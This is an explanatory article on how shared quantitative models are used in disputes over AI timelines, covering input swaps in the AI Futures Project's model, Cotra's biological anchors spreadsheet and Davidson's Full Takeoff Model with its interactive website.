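# Shared quantitative models in disputes over AI timelines

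## What a shared forecasting model is and what it is meant to do

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, estimated when the Automated Coder (AC) would arrive. AC is the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. Kokotajlo's central estimate was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. The dates alone don't explain the difference. Kokotajlo might expect AI to improve faster, Lifland might think a software engineer's job is harder to take over, or one of them might be more cautious about his own calculations.

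People can misjudge why two forecasters disagree about timelines. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued publicly that advanced AI is several decades away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says the crucial difference between him and Lifland is how much they think standard tests reveal about progress towards human-level AI, rather than how fast they expect scores on those tests to rise. Two people could agree on every score for the coming year and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. The same article analyses a survey of 421 forecasters, in which people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

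A shared model is a quantitative model that several parties to a dispute each run with their own inputs, to find which inputs account for the gap between their forecast dates. Kokotajlo had told a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that he and Lifland had "different preferred settings for various parameters". After the April update, another reader asked what the key disagreements were and how large. Lifland replied there with the results of taking the group's model with Kokotajlo's numbers and replacing two of them with his own.

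Both numbers concern an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. One is the time the horizon currently takes to double. The other is the horizon an AI must reach, at 80% success, to count as an Automated Coder.

| Inputs | Date of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | June 2028 |
| Kokotajlo's, with a doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 4 | October 2028 |
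| The same, with a required horizon of 125 years instead of 1 | December 2029 |
| Lifland's | November 2029 |

Two numbers account for the difference between these runs, and most of it comes from the required horizon. That gives Lifland and Kokotajlo a much narrower question to argue about than whether 2028 or 2030 is right. Lifland thought they differed on the horizon because Kokotajlo believes that a less reliable AI would be enough and that the tasks it must take over are shorter, partly because the two count hours differently when many people work on a task in parallel. Kokotajlo also argues that the AI need only handle tasks long enough for its abilities to keep ahead of the work, an argument Lifland admitted he did not fully understand.

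### The basic terms

*Takeoff* is the time AI takes to get from one high level of ability to a much higher one, whereas a timeline gives a date. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland usually measure it from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, so their takeoff figures are not directly comparable with Davidson's.

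Few forecasters believe in a single date, so they give a *forecast distribution*, which spreads probability over many dates. Its *median* is the date with half of the probability on each side. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* summarizes one early model's distribution as a more than 10% chance of transformative AI (AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution) by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. The median is therefore about 2055, with about a 20% chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive this century. Opinion has since moved toward earlier dates. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* says that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible and that current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

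Most of the models use computation as their unit of measurement. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so four orders of magnitude are a factor of 10,000. *Effective compute* is the computation used to train an AI, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. If a developer gets ten times as many chips and software ten times as good, its effective compute grows by two orders of magnitude.

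A *parameter* is a number that the user of a model can set. The *structure* is what stays fixed while parameters change, namely the equations and the choice of variables. Davidson's roughest estimate of takeoff has very little of either, which makes it a good illustration:

takeoff time = distance ÷ speed = 4 orders of magnitude ÷ 0.5 orders of magnitude per year = 8 years

The distance is the extra effective compute needed to get from the 20% level to the 100% level. Someone who thinks it is only two orders of magnitude can change that parameter and get four years. The objection that AI will speed up AI research along the way is about the model's structure, which assumes a fixed speed. Davidson's full model adds this feedback and some extra bottlenecks, and with his best-guess inputs it gives about five years.

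A *Monte Carlo simulation* accounts for uncertainty about a model's inputs. The user gives each parameter a range of values with probabilities. A computer draws one value for each parameter, runs the model, and repeats this many times, and the results form a forecast distribution. The website in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises 10,000 such draws for Davidson's model. The median of the draws can differ from the result of a single run with every parameter at its best guess. Davidson got about three years from the simulation and five from the single run, partly because the simulation excludes impossible combinations of values, such as an AI that is easy to train combined with a very long distance to cover.

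A *crux* is a disputed point that would change someone's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. The required time horizon is a crux between Kokotajlo and Lifland. They also differ by half a month on the doubling time, but this is barely a crux because it changes the result by only four months.

### Model output and what the forecaster believes

People who build models know that they have left things out, and many adjust the model's output by judgement to produce an *all-things-considered forecast*. When the AI Futures Model came out in December 2025, Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but his all-things-considered median was mid-2032. He added about a year and a half mainly to account for undiscovered mistakes and limitations in the model, and for the possibility that training data would slow progress in ways the equations do not represent. He also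 moved the date by which he was 90% confident the Automated Coder would arrive from 2062 to 2085.

Lifland had some reason to distrust the output. The group's previous model had given December 2028 for a similar but somewhat stronger milestone, and he had set his own median at 2030. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, he still thought 2030 looked closer to right.

Such corrections can also make a forecast earlier. Lifland's January 2026 forecast for AI that at least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was a year and a half earlier than the model's output, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). He thought the model made takeoff too slow because it leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Davidson left the median of his takeoff distribution almost unchanged,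 at about three years, but widened the distribution. The simulation had 80% of the probability between 0.8 and 12.5 years, and his own range was 0.3 to 20 years.

This limits what exchanging inputs to a shared model can explain. Lifland's experiment accounted for a gap of 17 months between two runs of the model, each with every parameter at its median. The median forecasts that he and Kokotajlo published that April were about two years apart. Some of their disagreement never entered the model. Lifland wrote of a "pure vibes-level difference", in that recent progress in coding agents felt to Kokotajlo, but not to him, as if it led to the Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028.

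### The procedure

Parties who use a shared model to examine a disagreement first agree on the milestone, then enter their inputs separately, compare the outputs, and exchange inputs.

Agreeing on the milestone is difficult, even among colleagues. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had three forecasters with separate inputs, and they discovered that they had not settled what they were forecasting. Their documentation implied that the dates allowed for non-technical delays, such as a government slowing AI down, but some of them had been assuming that development would go as fast as was technically feasible. All three now forecast on that assumption. Before they noticed the mismatch, anyone comparing their forecasts could have mistaken a disagreement about politics for one about AI.

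The definition of the Automated Coder milestone is hard to apply. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that no company faces the choice between firing all its engineers and giving up AI, so even Kokotajlo and Lifland could disagree about whether the milestone had been reached and have no way to settle it. The reply conceded the weakness and asked for a better idea. Another reader suggested waiting until a company's AI spending reaches a set fraction of its payroll, which an outsider might be able to measure.

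The parties enter their inputs separately so that each number is a real opinion, not one chosen to produce a particular date. The three forecasters tried not to look at results while picking values, though Lifland had seen the output of a simplified version before he set some of his, and they acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) announced a model with a link to the forecasting platform Elicit, where users could see what others had entered for various parameters. This makes disagreements easier to find, but a user who looks at others' inputs before choosing no longer supplies an independent estimate.

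Model outputs are comparable only if they report the same statistic and it is clear whose inputs produced them. In January 2026 several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, covered the new model as a change in Kokotajlo's forecast. The AI Futures Project objected that they had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the result of running the new model at median parameters, which is a different statistic. The newspapers had also mistaken the date on the model's website for Kokotajlo's, when it was the default result and used Lifland's inputs. The group has since switched the default to Kokotajlo's inputs.

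The last step is the *input swap*, which means running one party's model with the other party's values, all at once or one at a time. Any gap that remains is the *residual disagreement*, which was one month in Lifland's experiment. If it had been large, the two would have gone back to examine their private adjustments or the model's structure.

A swap is useful mostly for the conversation that follows. In a review of Cotra's report, Kokotajlo described how he answered people who asked for his views on timelines. If they had read the report, he went straight to one of its inputs, the distribution for how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, and explained why he thought the figures should be much lower. If they had not read it, he explained the framework first.

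### Three ways it can fail

The parties may disagree about the model's structure. In his review, Kokotajlo treated this as a minor problem. He argued that Cotra's model assumes almost nothing, and that someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can still use it by entering a very large training requirement and then whatever trend they expect in data gathering. That works for some objections, but it is less clear what someone like Erdil should enter in a model that extrapolates test results if he thinks the results are a poor guide. Kokotajlo himself wrote in December 2025 that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about the parameters.

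A swap can also trace a disagreement to a number that nobody can observe, such as the required time horizon. Kokotajlo and Lifland know they differ on this number, but for now they can only argue about it. Nobody has a stock of 125-year tasks to test an AI on, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged in August 2026 that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

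Finally, a shared model may influence its users' judgement. According to the AI Futures Project's record of past forecasts, Lifland's median for human-level AI fell from 2035 to 2032 in December 2024, partly because early versions of the group's first model gave earlier dates than he had expected. It rose to 2033 in July 2025, partly in response to corrections to that model, and to 2035 in November, based on interim results from its successor. Learning from a model is a good reason to build one, but an error in a shared model can move two people's forecasts in the same direction, and comparing their dates will not reveal it.

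### The main models

Cotra's biological anchors model came first, in 2020. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model followed in 2023, along with Epoch AI's website for running it. Epoch AI released a related economic model, GATE, in 2025. The timelines supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, appeared in April 2025. Its successor, the AI Futures Model, came out that December and was revised in April and August 2026.

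## How the biological anchors spreadsheet turns inputs into a date

Ajeya Cotra wrote her 2020 report on biological anchors for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. She wanted to estimate when an AI developer could first afford enough computation to train a transformative AI. Her model is compute-anchored, meaning it dates advanced AI by when enough computation to train it becomes available.

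During training, a neural network learns a task by trial and error. This takes more computation if the network is larger or each attempt at the task takes longer. Nobody has trained a transformative AI, so Cotra had no direct figure for the computation required and turned to biology. The human brain shows that some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. Cotra used estimates of how much computation a brain does, or how much evolution did to produce one, as *anchors*, the reference quantities that set the model's threshold.

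The calculation has four inputs. Two of them determine how much computation a developer can buy in a given year: the money it will spend on its largest training run, and the price of computation. The other two determine how much it needs: the *training requirement*, which is the number of FLOP it would take to train the AI with the algorithms of 2020, and the rate at which better algorithms reduce that number. The AI becomes affordable in the first year when

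spending × FLOP per dollar ≥ training requirement with 2020 algorithms ÷ gain from better algorithms since 2020

### The training requirement

Most of the work in the report went into this input. For an AI that resembles today's neural networks but has roughly the power of a brain, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses the formula

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the computation the AI performs per *subjective second*, the time it needs to process as much as a person does in one second. H is the *effective horizon length*, roughly how many subjective seconds of activity it takes to get one useful piece of feedback. The last term, KP^α, is the number of such pieces the AI needs. It grows with P, the size of the network, measured by the number of internal values that training adjusts. K and α are constants that Cotra estimated partly from experiments on existing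 networks.

F is based on estimates of the brain's computation. In a report published by Coefficient Giving, Joe Carlsmith gives a best guess of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for one type of brain model, but warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. Cotra centred her estimate ten times higher, at 10¹⁶, because engineered networks may be less efficient than brains.

She then inferred the size of the network from F. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP with each internal value per input. She guessed that an AI working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. Synapses fire about 0.1 to 2 times a second, people speak about 2.5 words a second, and a fighter pilot can react in about a tenth of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per internal value per second, so a network running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ values. Her central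 figure was 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

The horizon length was her biggest source of uncertainty, and she thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible. An AI that handles customer service calls could probably learn from very short stretches of text, since most of the work lies in producing sensible English. But a transformative AI might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting many years, and training those could require feedback on equally long stretches of activity. According to Karnofsky, technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis. Much depends on whether long tasks break down into short ones. An AI that has learned to write a good next sentence can produce an essay by repeating that step, without ever training on whole essays. (Horizon length in this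 sense describes how an AI learns. The time horizon that divides Kokotajlo and Lifland describes what a finished AI can do.)

Cotra's median requirement ranges from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on the horizon. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, that is about 30 million to 300 trillion years of experience. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

Three of the report's six anchors come from the short, medium and long horizons. The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood and has a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP. The genome anchor, at about 10³³, assumes a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The evolution anchor, at about 10⁴¹, is based on all the computation nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Cotra weighted and combined the six anchors. Epoch AI notes that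 she reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low.

### Algorithms, prices and spending

The other three inputs are trends. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) collects Cotra's reasons for each to compare her values with those of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests.

Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every 2 to 3.5 years, with a different rate for each anchor, because an anchor with a low requirement leaves less room for improvement. Her main evidence was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who trained six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the accuracy of the oldest. The 2019 classifier needed about 44 times less computation, a halving roughly every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because image classification is a narrow task with a clear score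 that many groups were trying to improve, while nobody could yet work directly on reducing the computation needed to train a transformative AI. She acknowledged having spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input, and Astral Codex Ten argues that her forecast went most wrong on this input.

She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Prices had been falling more slowly in the decade before the report, but the older, faster trend had lasted longer and continued through several changes of hardware. She also expected a one-off improvement of about six times from chips specialised for AI, and thought that optical computing or some other new technology might help later. She considered these estimates "unusually unstable" and trusted them only until about 2040.

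To forecast spending, she worked backwards from what a company might afford, guessing that by 2040 a developer could put hundreds of billions of dollars into a project to train a transformative AI. Salaries, data and smaller experiments could make the whole project cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computation for the final run, so she allotted about $100 billion to that run. To reach that from $1 billion in 2025, spending would have to double a little faster than every two and a half years. Because spending could not keep growing that fast indefinitely, she capped it at 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. For comparison, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's US GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme about 3.6% over its four peak years.

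### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on its largest training run in 2025 and a dollar buys 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Every 2.5 years, spending doubles and the price of computation halves. These are the values Hadshar gives for Cotra. Suppose also that the training requirement is 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms and halves every three years from 2020 onward.

| Year | Largest training run | FLOP per dollar | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
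|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 × 10³⁴ |
| 2035 | $16 billion | 6.1 × 10¹⁹ | 9.7 × 10²⁹ | 3.1 × 10³³ |
| 2045 | $256 billion | 9.7 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10³² | 3.1 × 10³² |

At the start of 2045 the developer can afford about four-fifths of what it needs, and it can afford the rest within a few months.

The same answer comes from dividing distance by speed, as in Davidson's rough estimate of takeoff. In 2025 the requirement is 6.9 orders of magnitude above what the developer can afford. Spending and prices each close the gap by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms close it by 0.10, for a total of 0.34:

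6.9 orders of magnitude ÷ 0.34 orders of magnitude per year ≈ 20 years

Each further order of magnitude in the requirement therefore adds about three years. Small choices about starting points also change the date, which would be about 2047 if the requirement began to fall only in 2025.

In the real spreadsheet the trends slow down or stop. Spending grows more slowly as it approaches the limit of 1% of GDP, and then can grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year. FLOP per dollar has a maximum, as does the total algorithmic improvement for each anchor. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts 1% of US GDP at $233 billion in 2021. If that limit rises by 3% a year, spending in the example reaches it in about 2047. After that, each further order of magnitude of compute takes more than four years instead of three. A requirement of 10³⁸ FLOP becomes affordable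 in about 2057, three years later than if spending had kept doubling.

### From a range of requirements to a range of dates

Nobody knows whether the requirement is 10³⁵ FLOP, so Cotra used a probability distribution over possible requirements. The spreadsheet calculates the probability for a particular year as the share of that distribution at or below the amount of compute a developer can afford that year, after adjusting for better algorithms.

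In the worked example, a developer in 2045 can afford a training run that would have taken 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The chance that enough computation is affordable by 2045 is therefore the chance that the requirement is 10³⁵ FLOP or less. If a user puts that chance at 40%, the result for 2045 is 40%. If the user puts another 5% between 10³⁵ and 10³⁶, which is affordable by 2048, the result for 2048 is 45%. Repeating this for every year produces the user's curve over requirements, with years instead of FLOP on the horizontal axis. The seven orders of magnitude between Cotra's shortest and longest horizons become a gap of more than 20 years.

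Almost all the uncertainty in the output comes from the requirement, because each of the three trends has a single value in any given year. Astral Codex Ten quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticising this. He thought the model was probably overconfident, since nobody knows how fast prices will fall or algorithms will improve either. A user can run the spreadsheet several times with different trends, but no single curve shows how uncertainty about the trends affects the forecast.

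With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the chance that enough computation is affordable is about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Epoch AI says the chance reaches 50% in 2052. It rises slowly after the middle of the century, partly because growth in spending has slowed by then, and partly because Cotra reserved 10% of the probability for requirements above all six anchors.

### Affordable computation and actual AI

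The 46% is the probability that someone could pay for the training run by 2050. The probability that transformative AI exists by then could be lower or higher.

The actual probability of transformative AI by a given year could be lower than the model's estimate because, besides computation, a developer needs to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the AI an enormous number of attempts at the tasks it must learn, which Karnofsky thinks could prove prohibitively difficult. The probability could be higher because someone might find a much more efficient way to train an AI, or because many specialised systems might together automate science without a single giant training run. Cotra expected the model to overestimate the probability in the near future and underestimate it more than 50 years out, so she considered it most useful for the years in between. When the AI researcher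 Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, Karnofsky responded in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that much of the criticism misread how the report connects its estimates of computation to a forecast of AI.

Cotra's own median in 2020 was 2050, a round number close to the model's output. In August 2022 she moved it to 2040 and gave a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2050. Her main reasons concerned the training requirement. She had originally pictured an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because it would speed up the development of everything else. An AI that does the work of one field can be smaller than one that does the work of every field. She also thought training it on short tasks such as coding could be enough, and that it wouldn't first need to be able to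 learn new skills as efficiently as people do.

Part of the ten-year move came from a new view of what the AI has to be able to do, although the definition of transformative AI stayed the same. In the worked example, the requirement would have to be about 2,500 times smaller to bring the date forward by ten years.

### What a reader could change

Cotra published the calculation in several files. A Python notebook produces the distribution over requirements. A blank template spreadsheet imports that distribution and turns it into dates, and three completed copies contain her best-guess, conservative and aggressive forecasts. The main settings in the template are these, next to the values Hadshar reports for Cotra:

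| Setting | Blank template | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Years for spending to double | 2 | 2.5 |
| Limit on spending, as a share of the largest economy | 1% | 1% |
| Yearly growth of that economy | 3% | 3% |
| Years for the requirement to halve | 2 for every anchor | 2 to 3.5, depending on the anchor |

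The difference in the first row reflects corrections that Cotra made in 2022. She had based her original figure on a chip that was already being phased out, and its successor did two to three times as much computation per dollar. Large companies also paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Together, these corrections multiply to between 6 and 14 times, consistent with the roughly tenfold difference in the table. In the worked example, a tenfold increase in FLOP per dollar brings the date forward by about three years, the same amount as a tenfold reduction in the requirement.

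A reader can also adjust each anchor separately, using cells in the template for its weight, the most that algorithms can improve under it, and the number of orders of magnitude by which to shift its whole distribution up or down. Two more cells hold the probability, for 2025 and for 2100, that the requirement is larger than all six anchors imply. Someone who thinks Cotra's requirements are all a thousand times too high only has to enter −3 for every anchor. Changing the shape of a distribution, or the formula behind it, requires editing the notebook.

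The blank template gives all six anchors equal weight and assigns zero probability to the requirement exceeding all of them. Cotra believed neither, so the unedited template's output is not her forecast or anyone else's.

### Bounds on a date

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the method and still relies on it. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he doubts that anyone will build transformative AI the way the calculation implies, through one enormous run of trial and error on very long tasks. He expects narrow systems to become useful first, attracting money and supplying data, until some combination of them can automate enough of science, a process mostly missing from the spreadsheet's inputs.

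He contrasts the method with climate models, which try to reach a best guess by including every major factor that could raise or lower the temperature. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had written in his review of Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* that her framework is to AI forecasting what climate models are to climate forecasting, and that everyone should derive their timelines from some variation on it. The two could agree on every input and still disagree about how much to trust the resulting date.

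Karnofsky thinks the method is good for showing which forecasts would be hard to defend. Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford about the largest training runs that anyone has reason to think necessary. These would train an AI ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take a huge amount of computation to attempt even once. Researchers would also have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Someone who thinks transformative AI is very unlikely by 2060 therefore needs to explain why that would not be enough. Karnofsky put the probability at 50% and could sympathise with anything from 25% to 75%.

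By 2100, developers could afford to repeat all the computation that animals have done in the history of evolution. In the worked example, with the limit on spending, they could afford it as early as about 2070 if algorithms keep improving at the same rate. Karnofsky put the probability for 2100 at two in three, and he found it hard to understand estimates below one in three or above 90%.

These ranges are so wide that the method, used in this way, does little to help settle a disagreement between 2045 and 2050. It is more useful when one person expects transformative AI within a few decades and another thinks it almost impossible this century.

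Karnofsky also used the biological anchors model to limit how much probability he gave to early dates. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, but had little sympathy for estimates above 50%. He argued that if long-horizon training were necessary, nobody could afford it by then, and 15 years might be too short to assemble the right data and training environments. The upper limit has held up worst, since forecasts with medians in the early 2030s, which imply a chance above 50% by 2036, are now common. Karnofsky's argument about what developers could afford relied on Cotra's projections, including her slow rate of algorithmic progress, so an error in that rate weakened his upper limit as well as the model's projected date.

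## Takeoff models with feedback, and the websites that let anyone run them

In Cotra's spreadsheet, algorithms, prices and spending follow separate trends, and none of them speeds up as AI improves. Even if AI could do half of a chip designer's work, the price of computation would still fall at the same rate. Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model to add this feedback. He kept Cotra's idea of a training requirement, but replaced her fixed trends with an economy in which AI does part of the work.

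The model simulates a feedback loop. More effective compute in the largest training run lets AI do more tasks. AI then adds to research and economic output, and investors spend more on AI. Better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets raise effective compute again, and the model repeats the calculation for the next short time step.

### From effective compute to tasks

The loop starts from a product of three quantities:

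effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Effective compute is the product of software, FLOP per dollar and spending, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. This holds when the rates are continuously compounded, as Davidson's are. If software grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 25% and spending at 20%, effective compute grows at 75%.

Davidson then needs to know how many tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute. He counts cognitive tasks, including the mental parts of manual jobs, and weights them by their economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year of making automation a priority, and there is enough computation to run the AI in place of the people now doing the task.

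Davidson's best guess is that automating all cognitive tasks would take a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that 10³² FLOP would be enough for 20% of them. This difference of four orders of magnitude is the *effective FLOP gap*, which serves as the distance in his rough estimate of takeoff. The 10³⁶ figure comes from Cotra's work on biological anchors. Davidson estimated the gap himself and considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

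The summary of his report that Open Philanthropy published gives several weak pieces of evidence for the size of the gap. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and he thought that one 300 times larger would still fall short of the 20% level, which leaves room for a gap of at most nine orders of magnitude. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. Data on human brains suggest about two, because a very speculative extrapolation implies that a brain ten times larger would add 120 IQ points. The gap would be wider if some tasks require training on much longer stretches of activity, and narrower if partly automating a job is so awkward that AI capable of it could almost do the whole job.

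None of this evidence measures the gap directly, and the result depends heavily on its size. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer called the gap the most important parameter. In Davidson's own analysis, it ranks second in importance for takeoff speed, behind the training requirement.

### From tasks to research

According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* on the model's website, three equations of the same type govern the production of goods and services, hardware research and software research. Leaving out machines and equipment, each combines the work done on different tasks like this:

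output = (average over all tasks of (work on the task)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ is negative, so plenty of work on one task cannot fully make up for a shortage on another. The further ρ is below zero, the more the scarcest task limits the total.

Suppose AI takes over a share x of the tasks. The people who were doing them move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human work. If AI does just enough to keep pace on its own tasks, total output rises by the same factor. If AI does an unlimited amount, its tasks stop being a constraint, and the equation gives

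largest possible increase = (1/(1 − x))^(1 − 1/ρ)

With Davidson's best guess of ρ = −0.5, the exponent is 3. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three-quarters multiplies it by between 4 and 64. Most of the benefit comes when few tasks are left for people to do.

The full model also includes tasks that only machines and equipment can perform. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no extra equipment would raise economic output about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. Software research depends on computation for experiments in the same way, so a shortage of chips can slow progress even when AI researchers are abundant.

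### From research back to effective compute

Research becomes harder as the easy ideas run out. Davidson represents this by linking progress to all the research done so far:

software ∝ (cumulative software research)^1.25

FLOP per dollar ∝ (cumulative hardware research)^5

Each doubling of cumulative hardware research doubles FLOP per dollar about five times, but each round of five doublings takes twice as much research as the last. A sudden increase in funding therefore takes effect slowly. If growth in yearly hardware spending jumps from 5% to 17%, growth in cumulative spending takes about eight years to pass 10%.

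The exponents also determine whether software progress can keep accelerating through the feedback loop. If AI did all the software research and its output rose in proportion to software quality, each doubling of quality would take less time than the last with an exponent above 1, and more time with an exponent below 1. Davidson's 1.25 is close enough to 1 that a modest error could change the outcome, as could a shortage of computation for experiments.

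Investment follows rules that Davidson set by hand and called "hacky". It speeds up at *wake-up*, his term for when people recognise AI's economic potential. He assumes this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. The number of people working on software research then grows by 25% a year instead of 20%, and human and capital inputs to hardware research grow by 17% instead of 4%. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run roughly triples every year until it reaches a limit.

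With human investment alone, the best-guess settings give a takeoff of about 12 years. Adding automation cuts it to about five. The loop also brings forward the date of full automation, as a comparison in Open Philanthropy's summary shows:

| Training requirement, 2020 algorithms | FLOP gap, orders of magnitude | Cotra's model | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
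| 10³⁶ FLOP | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ FLOP | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

The last column gives the date of full cognitive automation, which is a higher bar than the transformative AI in Cotra's column, so the real shift is larger than it looks. Between the top and bottom rows, Cotra's date moves by 19 years and Davidson's by only 12, so two people who disagree about the training requirement can get dates much further apart in Cotra's model than in Davidson's. Davidson's dates span fewer years partly because the gap widens down the table. For a given training requirement, a wider gap means AI starts helping with research at a lower level of effective compute, so takeoff begins earlier and lasts longer, and full automation arrives sooner.

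### The website

Epoch AI wrote the code for the model and built the website takeoffspeeds.com, where anyone can run it. In the site's playground, users enter values for the training requirement, the FLOP gap, the returns to research, ρ and dozens of less important parameters. They can also consult Davidson's preferred values and his reasons for them. The site then produces graphs of variables including software, hardware, spending and world output, and tables that summarise the results. According to Epoch AI, the site also has a mathematical description of the model and four ready-made reports. Two summarise simulations with different assumptions about the training requirement, one ranks the parameters by importance, and one compares scenarios side by side.

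The presets set every parameter at once to best-guess, conservative or aggressive values. "Conservative" and "aggressive" refer to the speed of takeoff, so the aggressive preset does not necessarily give the earliest defensible date for full automation. An aggressive FLOP gap, for example, is narrow, which makes takeoff faster but delays full automation if the training requirement is fixed.

When the site launched, Kokotajlo urged people to spend ten minutes trying to make the model match their intuitions, and to see how hard that was. He also suggested that they go through the five or ten most important parameters, change each one they had an opinion about, and watch the effect. He had done this himself, starting from the best-guess preset and lowering the training requirement to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, among other changes. In the resulting scenario, AI automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and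 32% in 2026, and runaway progress began in mid-2028. This was close to a story about the coming years that he had written almost two years earlier. The match is weak evidence for either, since he had written the story with Cotra's framework and the same training requirement in mind.

Failing to find a match can be more informative. A user who expects full automation in 2100 might discover that the model gives that date only with a training requirement they find absurd, and have to reconsider. But the difficulty could also come from something the model leaves out. Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years without a very large training requirement. Someone who expects a shortage of good training data to delay automation of the harder tasks expects a takeoff that long, but the model has no variable for data.

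### A counterintuitive result

Suppose a user decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more computation than she had thought, but keeps her estimate for the easiest 20%. She raises the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and widens the gap from four orders of magnitude to seven, so the 20% level stays at 10³². The model now puts wake-up about two and a half years *earlier*, although she has learned nothing about easy tasks.

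A critic of the model found this result and traced it to the code. The program divides the FLOP gap into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale, and uses steps of the same size to place the thresholds below 20%. It puts the 10% threshold one and a half steps below the 20% threshold, and the 5% threshold two and a half steps below. When the user widens the gap, each step grows from 0.57 orders of magnitude to one, and the lower thresholds fall:

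| Share of tasks AI can do | Best guess: FLOP needed, as a power of ten | After the user's change |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.0 | 39.0 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 35.0 |
| 20% | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 10% | 31.1 | 30.5 |
| 5% | 30.6 | 29.5 |
| Automation begins | 30.0 | 28.5 |

The 6% threshold that triggers wake-up falls about tenfold, from 10^30.7 to 10^29.7 FLOP, because the model has no setting that moves the upper thresholds without also moving the lower ones. The critic rewrote the code so that every threshold below 20% was a fixed fraction of the 20% threshold. With the rewritten code, the same change of view left wake-up where it was, and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

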